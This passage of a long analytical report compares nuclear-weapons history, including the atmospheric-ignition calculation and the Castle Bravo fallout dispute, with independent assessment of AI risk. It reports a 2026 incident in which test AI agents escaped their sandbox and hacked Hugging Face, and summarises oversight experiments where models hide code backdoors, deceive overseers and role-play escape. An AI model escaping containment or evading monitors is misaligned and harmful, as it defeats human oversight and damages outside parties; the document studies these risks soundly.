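# Nuclear-weapons history as a precedent for independent scientific assessment of AI risk

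## The argument from nuclear history and the terms it uses

Independent scientific assessment of AI risk is research by people who do not answer to the companies that build advanced AI systems into what harm those systems could do and how likely that harm is. Many who call for it argue from the history of nuclear weapons. They say that the officials and scientists who ran the weapons programmes misjudged or played down the dangers, and that scientists outside those programmes corrected them. They treat the nuclear case as a precedent, which is a past case offered as a reason to expect or do something in a present one.

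Nuclear comparisons of other kinds are common in writing about AI. They spread soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024), officials were looking for an earlier technology that had offered hope of progress but also threatened mass destruction, and nuclear weapons were the "obvious analogue". In September 2026, War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* described the comparison as having won out over more than fifty others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Much of this writing concerns arms races and treaties. Hatz's review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) sorted 43 scholarly works into four problem areas, none of which is the question of who should assess the risk. The section "When the comparison between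 nuclear weapons and AI holds, and when it fails" returns to this review.

### From fission to the test ban

In 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. No institution then had the job of judging where the discovery might lead, so individual physicists took on that job. An essay on Portside recounts how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that an enormously powerful weapon was within reach and that Hitler's scientists knew it.

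The warning helped to launch the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. On 2 December 1942 its scientists in Chicago produced the first engineered, self-sustaining chain reaction. That year, physicists on the project also asked whether an atomic explosion could start a runaway fusion reaction in the air, now known as atmospheric ignition. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, because the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions released it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. The scientists who judged this risk were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work.

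The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some of the project's scientists then began to address the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) dates that organisation's founding, by scientists who had built the bomb, to November 1945. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine also founded by scientists from the project, followed in December. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote much of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which proposed international control of nuclear technology. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, the Soviet Union rejected a revised version, the Baruch Plan,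 because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead.

The United States meanwhile gave its own programme to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). From 1947 to 1975 the AEC built and tested nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and judged the safety of both. Much of the argument from nuclear history rests on the fact that one agency did all three.

The AEC did take scientific advice. Oppenheimer chaired its General Advisory Committee, and in 1949 he opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, which draws most of its power from fusion, because he considered it a weapon of genocide (Nautilus, *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*). President Harry Truman went ahead regardless. *Introduction* (Mecklin, 2025) describes an 81-kiloton explosion at Enewetak Atoll in April 1951 as the first of a series of tests towards the new weapon.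 In 1952 the United States exploded a full thermonuclear device.

The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, although its designers had expected 6. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion scatters downwind, seriously exposed more than a thousand people. Over the following years, the AEC and scientists outside it argued publicly about how fallout from atmospheric testing affected human health. The United Nations set up a scientific committee on the subject, UNSCEAR, in 1955. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

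Over those twenty-five years, the job of judging nuclear risk passed from a few worried physicists to the bomb's designers, and then to an agency with a stake in the answer. After 1954, that agency, its outside critics and an international committee contested the role.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Risk assessment is finding out what harm a technology could do, how likely that harm is and how certain the findings are, while risk management is deciding what to do about it. Bethe and his colleagues assessed the risk of atmospheric ignition when they calculated whether the air could burn. The people who then let the Trinity test proceed were managing that risk, because they had to decide whether the calculation was reliable enough to justify going ahead.

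An assessment should also keep severity, probability and confidence separate. Homeland Security Newswire points out that once a calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice looks tolerable by comparison, although the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. Confidence is harder still to judge for AI. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who pioneered the methods behind today's systems, distinguishes what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and experts disagree mostly about the latter. Goudarzi (2025), in *Introduction*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as saying there is "nowhere near a consensus view on what the next decade of AI holds". An honest assessment of AI may therefore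 mostly describe what is unknown.

People who argue from the nuclear case often slip from the question of who should assess the danger to the question of who should manage it. Senator Edward Markey's opinion article in Scientific American, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, holds that decisions about the use of AI "cannot be left to tech companies alone". Someone could reject that claim about who should decide and still want outsiders to measure the danger, or could accept it and trust the companies' measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an American proposal that explicitly separates the two roles. Federally sponsored research centres, which take no money from the companies whose models they would examine, would assess the danger, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

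In this report, an independent assessment is one made by people whose pay, career, data, agenda and right to publish are not controlled by those whose technology they assess. A university researcher with a secure salary may still depend on a company for every measurement, and a consultant with full access to a system may have signed away the right to describe it. Even if both were honest, their assessments would not be independent.

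### Who judges AI risk in late 2026

Much of the assessment of AI risk comes from developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their own models and publish the results. They also hire or invite outside evaluators, who see what the developer agrees to show them. Governments are involved too. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and US executive order 14409 directs federal agencies to benchmark the most advanced models. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, discussed in the section "Scientific panels that review the evidence on AI risk".

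An incident in July 2026 showed how important these arrangements are. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, systems that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, and Fortune's reporting, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Scanlon and Egan of the Center for a New American Security write that OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. They call the incident the first publicly known case of models escaping such an environment and hacking into outside systems.

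The public therefore learned of the breach from the victim before hearing from the developer. Outside investigators have since examined what the agents did (see "Bodies that would test, inspect and investigate AI developers"). The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the case as evidence about loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

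### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Those who build a dangerous technology tend to misjudge or understate its risks, or the public cannot rely on what they say about them.
2. In the nuclear case, outside scientists with access to the facts corrected such judgements.
3. Their corrections affected policy.
4. AI resembles the nuclear case in the respects that made this possible.

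Therefore AI needs independent assessment, by people with access to the systems and the facts.

Ó hÉigeartaigh comes close to making the full argument. According to the summary of his essay in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists December 11th 2025* (2025), a newsletter that a local peace group reposted, "independent voices on AI's science, risks, and governance" are needed more than ever. He thinks the *Bulletin*, which exists because bomb scientists decided in 1945 to speak to the public, is well placed to supply them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI safety, starts from the calculation that preceded the Trinity test. He argues that companies should likewise calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they release one. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in PC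 Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. But Tegmark asks the developers to do the calculation themselves, by a method that several companies would agree on. He is asking for rigour but not independence, and the Trinity calculation was also done by people inside the bomb project.

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published by Common Dreams, draws a different lesson from the same history, which is that the scientists who build such things have influence and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. That may well be true, but it relies on insiders' consciences, and the four premises are about what to do when conscience is not enough.

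Castle Bravo supports Premise 1, on the builders' judgement, because the designers got the yield badly wrong. The word "understate" fits AI less well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nautilus reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models do what people intend), put the chance above 10% within ten years. These are personal statements, not any company's official assessment, but they hardly suggest that the industry is playing down its dangers.

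They do support the other half of the premise. Coxon felt obliged to add that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". J. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies the social effects of technology, suspects in *Strange Stability* that apocalyptic talk from well-funded experts may be an attempt to rebuild something like the military-industrial complex, with the job security that came with it. A reader with no access to the models cannot tell whether an alarm or a reassurance is sincere or a sales pitch. The section "How the chance of catastrophe was estimated before the first bomb test, and for AI" tests premise 1 against the builders' own calculations, and "What official assessments leave out, from fire damage to nuclear winter" tests it against the effects that official studies of nuclear war left out.

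Premise 2 requires scientists who were really outsiders and also knew the facts, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet. Matias takes his main example from a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, also called *Strange Stability*. In 1968 Bethe and another physicist, Richard Garwin, published an article in *Scientific American* against a weapon that their first draft had supported. A later generation took them as the model of the independent nuclear scientist, unaware that both held contracts with weapons makers at the time. Bethe was well informed partly because he had never left the weapons world. Matias still supports independent assessment, and wants people in universities, government, nonprofits and auditing firms to have stable jobs providing it, as people already do for medicines, cars and food. "Independence, tested on the dispute over radioactive fallout" covers whether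 outsiders did correct the AEC, and "Open access to knowledge and the case for secrecy" covers how much they could know.

Premise 3, the claim about policy, is the easiest to take for granted. Treaties between rival powers have many causes, so the 1963 treaty can't be credited solely to the scientists who had warned about fallout, even though it looks like a victory for them. Scientists also suffered clear defeats. Oppenheimer's advice in 1949 did not stop the hydrogen bomb. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the young federation of atomic scientists had some early success lobbying for civilian control of nuclear energy, after which the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities went after its members with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies. If outside scientists were right and governments ignored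 them, the precedent supports assessment as a source of truth but gives much less reason to expect that it will make anyone safer. The fallout section traces the effect of the public dispute, and "Scientific assessment shared between rival states" covers the seismology negotiators needed before they could agree on a wider test ban.

Even sympathetic experts hesitate over premise 4, the likeness between the two cases. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists, who found the comparison informative but incomplete. They noted that states developed and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive AI, and that the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons are comparatively well understood, while those of AI remain uncertain. Premise 4 requires only that outsiders could obtain the relevant facts about AI, understand them and publish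 their findings, which is much less than a general resemblance. The section "When the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds, and when it fails" weighs the differences against this requirement.

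## How the chance of catastrophe was estimated before the first bomb test, and for AI

The atmospheric ignition case supports only half of premise 1, the claim about the builders' judgement. The physicists who built the bomb took the danger seriously and got the answer right. But until 1973 nobody outside the weapons programme could read their full calculation, and the public learned of it through odds of "three in a million", which the calculation does not contain. Max Tegmark and his co-authors have since proposed a similar number for AI. How much people should trust such numbers depends on who can examine the reasoning behind them.

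### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 about eight physicists were working at Berkeley, California, on the theory of the bomb. They were already considering a larger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Hans Bethe described the episode in a 1991 interview, and Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into oxygen and carbon and release a lot of energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen react too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

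Robert Oppenheimer called this a "terrible possibility" and took a long train journey to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe, who was in the group, placed it in 1942. By Compton's later account, they also discussed whether hydrogen in the oceans might fuse. The two men decided to continue the project, because German scientists might also be building a bomb, and to find out how large the danger was.

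Bethe, meanwhile, said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and his own check showed that two nitrogen nuclei were extremely unlikely to penetrate each other and react. Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. Teller, who had raised the alarm, still had Emil Konopinski do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the refutation in report LA-602.

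The three authors compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. At such temperatures, electrons break free of their atoms and emit radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes, carrying energy away. Burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The authors therefore calculated the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor. The reaction dies out if this ratio stays above 1.

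Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the paper deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever there was uncertainty. It assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion released as much energy as a particularly productive reaction. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter. At a little over 10 million electronvolts, or more than a hundred billion degrees, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, which the paper called disquieting.

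The report gave two further reasons for confidence. First, to keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air large enough for the particles released by fusion to hit other nuclei before escaping. The report put the radius of that ball at 57 metres, and no bomb then under consideration could heat that much air to the required temperature. Second, the electrons in a ball of that size would pass extra energy to the light travelling through it, a process called Compton scattering. According to the report's summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this effect would "make a chain reaction in air impossible".

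The conclusions on the last page are more cautious than the summary. The authors thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allowed a remote chance that the air might burn in a more complicated way that they had not modelled. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a catastrophic shock and contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In their final sentence, they called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

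In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares this sentence with the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released the model. In Häggström's view, the builders in both cases admitted that their argument was unfinished and went ahead anyway.

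The dates weaken his comparison. LA-602 was written in 1946, a year after the Trinity test, and already considered bombs far larger than the one tested there, so its call for further work can't have been a warning ignored in July 1945. Bethe later maintained that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that the calculations had shown energy losses exceeding energy production "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature. Both accounts came from inside the project, after the test.

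The physicists' conduct counts against the idea that people building a technology always understate its dangers. One physicist raised the worry, another tried to refute it, and a third redid the work on assumptions that made catastrophe more likely. But outsiders could not have known this at the time, because LA-602 stayed secret until 1973. According to Bethe, even Compton never saw the calculations. Anyone told that the physicists had ruled out a disaster would have had to take their word for it, with no way to tell this sound calculation from the mistaken one that later preceded the Castle Bravo test.

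### Where "three in a million" came from

The odds first appeared in 1959, in an article by the novelist Pearl Buck for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck described a conversation with Compton about Oppenheimer's visit. In her account, which Inside Science quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above "approximately three in one million". The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work continued.

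Buck's figure was thus a limit on the risk that Compton would accept. It became an estimate only because the calculated odds supposedly fell just below it. LA-602 cannot be the source, because it calculates a ratio of energies and gives no probability.

Many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. If Bethe was also right that Compton had not seen the calculations, the best-known estimate of this risk came from Buck's account of what Compton remembered about an analysis he had not read.

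In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He cited Buck's figure as a probability, although LA-602 had been public for two years. Bethe replied in the same journal in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Officials then asked the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, one of the two American centres of bomb design, to re-examine the question. Its director, Roger Batzel, replied in a classified letter that "extremely conservative calculations" ruled out a runaway reaction in the air or the sea, even with unrealistically powerful bombs.

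Later writers changed the number by accident. Horgan, in a note to his interview with Bethe, gave the odds as slightly less than "one in three million", about nine times smaller than Buck's figure. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeated this version. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gave the odds as less than 3×10⁻⁵, or three in a hundred thousand, ten times larger than Buck's figure, though it called the story apocryphal. The largest of these figures is ninety times the smallest. Readers could not catch the errors by checking the number against its derivation, because nobody has produced a calculation that yields any of these figures.

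### The Compton constant

Engels, Tegmark and colleagues named their proposed measure of AI risk, the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control, the "Compton constant" after this episode. They point out that American regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies. Aircraft must have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and nuclear reactors must have less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of core damage per year. For AI, there is no agreed estimate to compare with such a limit. Engels and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, considers loss of control the likely outcome. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the chance is negligible, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at roughly 10 to 20%.

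Their paper examines one method of keeping control, scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. It does not calculate the constant for any real system. The researchers tested existing language models in four games, each with an overseer against a model trying to get past it. They rated the models in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict who will win. They then fitted lines to show how skill at each role rises with a model's general ability, based on a public ranking of chatbots.

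They used these lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model checks a somewhat more capable one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each check. With three checks that each succeed 80% of the time, the chain succeeds about 51% of the time.

The results are for a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. In chess, a player rated 400 points lower can expect to win about one game in eleven. The last column of the table is the remainder.

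| Game | The overseer's task | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a party game | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a concealed flaw in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a role-played AI from escaping | 9.4% | 90.6% |

A judge who tossed a coin in the debate game would be right half the time, so even the best result is barely better than chance. Success rates fall further as the gap widens.

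If people have to rely on such oversight repeatedly, the risks add up. Engels and colleagues suppose that a test of control occurs at regular intervals of length τ, that each carries the same probability of failure p, and that a single failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after time t is then

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

This chance shrinks in the same way as the radioactivity of a decaying substance, so it has a half-life, the time after which control is as likely lost as kept:

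t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With one test a year and a 10% chance of failure each time, the half-life is about 6.6 years. With a 1% chance, it is about 69 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction in order to continue developing AI. Häggström warns that if every new model carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after a few dozen releases (about 35, by the same formula).

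The formula holds only if p stays the same and the result of one test is no evidence about the next. If AI systems keep getting more capable, p may rise. If the uncertainty is mostly about whether a method of oversight works at all, a few successes are evidence that it does, and the later risks are lower than the formula implies. The half-life is useful mainly as a reminder that a risk that looks acceptable once may be unacceptable if taken repeatedly.

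### Whether the figure of 90% deserves the comparison

Tegmark told The Guardian that his calculation, modelled on Compton's, put the chance of an existential threat from highly advanced AI at 90%. The paper's main text contains no such estimate. The closest figures are the failure rates of 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames, which Tegmark may have had in mind.

If so, the figure depends heavily on choices that could easily have been different. The same method gives a failure rate of 48% for Debate, and the rates would generally be lower with a smaller gap in ability. Failing to stop an opponent in a game is also very different from losing control of a real system, and even more different from an existential threat.

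Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they told the models to behave deceptively, which may not resemble deception that a model develops in training, and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They measured single acts of oversight and assumed that the steps in a chain of them would be independent, although errors at one step might affect the next. In the code game, stronger models did better mostly because their programs were more likely to work, and the flaws they hid were no harder to spot. The measured trend therefore partly reflects programming skill. They call their work a "first small step", which seems right, and recommend repeating it in more realistic settings before anyone treats the result as an estimate of the risk of losing control.

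LA-602 was much better reasoned than the estimates for AI. The relevant physical quantities were known, so LA-602 could set the doubtful ones at dangerous values, and it still found that the reaction would die out. AI researchers can't yet do the equivalent because they have no settled theory of AI behaviour from which to work out the worst values. Without one, Hinton and LeCun have no shared calculation in which one could show the other a mistake, as Bethe did when he pointed to faulty assumptions in Teller's calculation and Teller conceded.

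The AI paper is more open, though, than LA-602 or the physicists' work of 1942. Engels and colleagues work at a university and published their method and its weaknesses, so any reader can see how they got 9.4% and dispute it. They write that a more realistic test would train models to act against their overseers, but that many of the models belong to companies that do not allow outsiders to retrain them. Premise 2 requires outsiders to have access to the facts, and these researchers had less of that access than the physicists of 1942 did.

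### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Even a careful calculation may contain an error that its authors have missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. Suppose that scientists calculate the chance of a catastrophe X. Their answer is really the chance of X on the condition that their argument, A, is sound. The chance that matters to everyone else is

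P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product covers the case in which the argument is sound. Reports on a risk usually leave out the second, which covers the case in which the argument is flawed.

Buck's figure of 3×10⁻⁶ is a convenient example, although no calculation supports it. Suppose this is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, the chance is 1 in 100 if the argument is flawed, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is flawed. The sound case contributes almost exactly 3×10⁻⁶ and the flawed case contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1.3×10⁻⁵, more than four times the original estimate, and over three-quarters of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original estimate more precise would hardly change the total.

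A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospital drug charts, where a mistake can kill, suggest that 1 to 2% of doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues argue only that physicists are unlikely to be many orders of magnitude more reliable.

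The effect is largest where the calculated probability is smallest. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. No human argument is that reliable, so readers learn almost nothing about the total risk from such a figure, except that the speaker sees no way for the disaster to happen. The same applies to Bethe's "simply impossible", which sets the first product to zero but does not change the second. Bethe was right about the physics, but a reader who could not follow it would still have had to ask how often experts who say "impossible" are wrong.

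An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the reliability of each separately. In LA-602, the theory was the physics of nuclei and radiation, the model was a ball of hot air that burned outwards, and the calculations put numbers to that model. LA-602 exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses, which protected its conclusion against a wrong value in the model, but not against an arithmetic error or the "less simple" form of burning that it admits it did not consider.

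Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as easily as raise it. But nearly all the possible errors in a very small estimate would make it too low, and by the same reasoning, doubt should mostly lower a very high estimate such as Tegmark's 90%. If there is an even chance that his argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it is, the total risk falls to 50%. These inputs are only illustrative, but so weak an argument for a high number should leave people closer to what they believed before they heard it.

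A more practical objection is that this reasoning could be used to forbid almost anything, because no argument is ever certain. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) discusses a similar worry, that a terrible enough outcome would justify stopping any activity, however improbable the harm. He thinks the worry is reasonable in general but has little force for AI, where experts propose probabilities that are far from tiny. He also insists that those who want to set the risk aside need the stronger case, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating one. The crude ceiling he suggests for a risk to the whole species is the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million flights; Compton's supposed limit was thirty times higher.

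Ord and colleagues suggest making progress without certainty by finding a second, independent argument, so that both would have to be wrong for the danger to remain. Manhattan Project scientists did some of this. Bethe asked whether nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other, and Konopinski's group later asked whether the reaction could produce enough energy to make up for what it lost. However, the two arguments relied on much of the same physics, and both came from colleagues in one secret project.

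### What outside review adds to a number

In civil nuclear power, reviewers did examine an official estimate. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which the AEC had begun. His team traced how failures of valves, pumps and operators could combine into a serious accident, estimated the probability of each failure, and used these estimates to calculate an overall risk. The study's summary compared this risk favourably with everyday dangers.

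The commission later appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group thought the method valuable but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. It said it could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stated that it no longer considered the overall figure for accident risk reliable.

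Lewis's reviewers were not fully independent, since the regulator had chosen them, but they had not produced the study and could read how Rasmussen's team had done it. That was enough for them to correct officials' overconfidence in the number. They probably could not have done so if the study had stayed secret for decades, as LA-602 did.

Reviewers can also uncover an estimate that an organisation already has but does not use. Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the accident commission that they had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked the agency's engineers, who put the chance at about 1 in 100. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that it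 was too cold to fly, but their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA. As in the Manhattan Project, the people who understood the hazard were insiders, but here the managers preferred the more reassuring estimate.

Outsiders therefore do not need to know more than the builders to be useful. They mainly change the estimate of P(not A) in the formula for flawed arguments, the chance that the argument is wrong. In the example based on Buck's figure, suppose that competent reviewers searched for errors, found none, and reduced that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The total risk would drop from 1.3×10⁻⁵ to about 4×10⁻⁶. If they found sloppy work and raised the chance to 1 in 100, the total would climb to about 10⁻⁴, even though the builders' own estimate had not changed. Reviewers can't justify either change from the final number alone, so a review adds little unless they can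 examine the data and the method.

Tegmark's proposal has the same weakness. He suggests that several AI companies calculate the Compton constant and agree on a value, and he told The Guardian that such a consensus would create the "political will" for global safety rules. It might, but if the companies share a method, they would also share its mistakes, and their agreement would do little to reduce the chance that all of them are wrong.

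## Independence, tested on the dispute over radioactive fallout

Reviewers who can read the builders' data and check their method may still be unable to contradict them. Five questions follow from the earlier definition of independent assessment:

1. Who employs the assessors and controls their careers?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who controls the data?
4. Who sets the questions?
5. Who can stop or delay publication?

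Few assessors do equally well on all five questions, so saying where an assessor depends on the builders is more useful than calling it independent or not. The dispute over fallout from nuclear tests is a good case for trying out the questions because a government agency, a national academy, a United Nations committee, university scientists and a citizens' group in Missouri all studied the same hazard between 1954 and the 1970s.

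### Castle Bravo and the ash from a fishing boat

The Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States exploded on 1 March 1954, yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected 5 or 6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the excess came from the bomb's new solid fuel, lithium deuteride. Some 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when a neutron hits it. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute little. But very fast neutrons also break up lithium-7, producing tritium and releasing another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than its designers had calculated. More careful arithmetic would not have caught the mistake, because their model left out this reaction.

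The wind blew further south than forecast and carried fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Ten days later the AEC announced that it had moved 264 people off nearby atolls as a precaution, that they had unexpectedly received some radiation, and that all were well. The boat, still at sea at the time, reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March, and doctors diagnosed acute radiation injury in its 23 crewmen.

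Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist at a medical college in Osaka, tested tuna from the catch at the city's market and found it highly radioactive. He took the night train to Yaizu and measured the boat's radioactivity. The same day, he wrote to the chairman of the AEC to ask which radioactive substances the bomb had produced, so that doctors could treat the crew. According to the Tokyo Tech Museum and Archives' *Scientist Yasushi Nishiwaki in the Nuclear Age*, he got no reply.

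Japanese scientists worked out the answer themselves. Kenjiro Kimura's laboratory at the University of Tokyo began analysing ash from the boat on 18 March and had identified about 30 radioactive nuclides by May (Mizukawa, 2015, *Late Japanese physicist stirred international opinion against nuclear weapons*). One of them was uranium-237, which forms when a very fast neutron knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium-238. Half of any uranium-237 decays within a week, so a laboratory that started a few months later would have found almost none.

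In August, at a conference in Belgium, Nishiwaki gave his measurements to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at a London hospital. A bomb that drew most of its energy from fusion should have left fairly little debris from splitting uranium, but the ash contained a great deal, along with large amounts of uranium-237. By October Rotblat had inferred from the ash that the bomb had a third stage, a closely guarded feature of its design. An ordinary fission bomb had set off the fusion fuel, and fast neutrons from the fusion had then split a surrounding jacket of uranium-238. This last stage added much of the explosive power and most of the fallout. Rotblat shared his finding with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose 1955 manifesto with Einstein led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists (see "Scientific assessment shared between rival states").

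Both men were outsiders who had gained expertise on wartime atomic projects. Rotblat had left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb, and Nishiwaki had taken part in the Japanese army's project. Nishiwaki also had private funding for his European tour, about two million yen from supporters and businesses in Osaka. But their greatest advantage was luck, because they would have had much less to analyse if the wind had blown as forecast.

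The Japanese government stopped inspecting fish for radioactivity at the end of 1954 and accepted two million dollars from the United States a few days later. The welfare ministry had not published the scientific basis for ending the inspections, so Nishiwaki and other scientists wrote to ask for it.

### The AEC's reassurances

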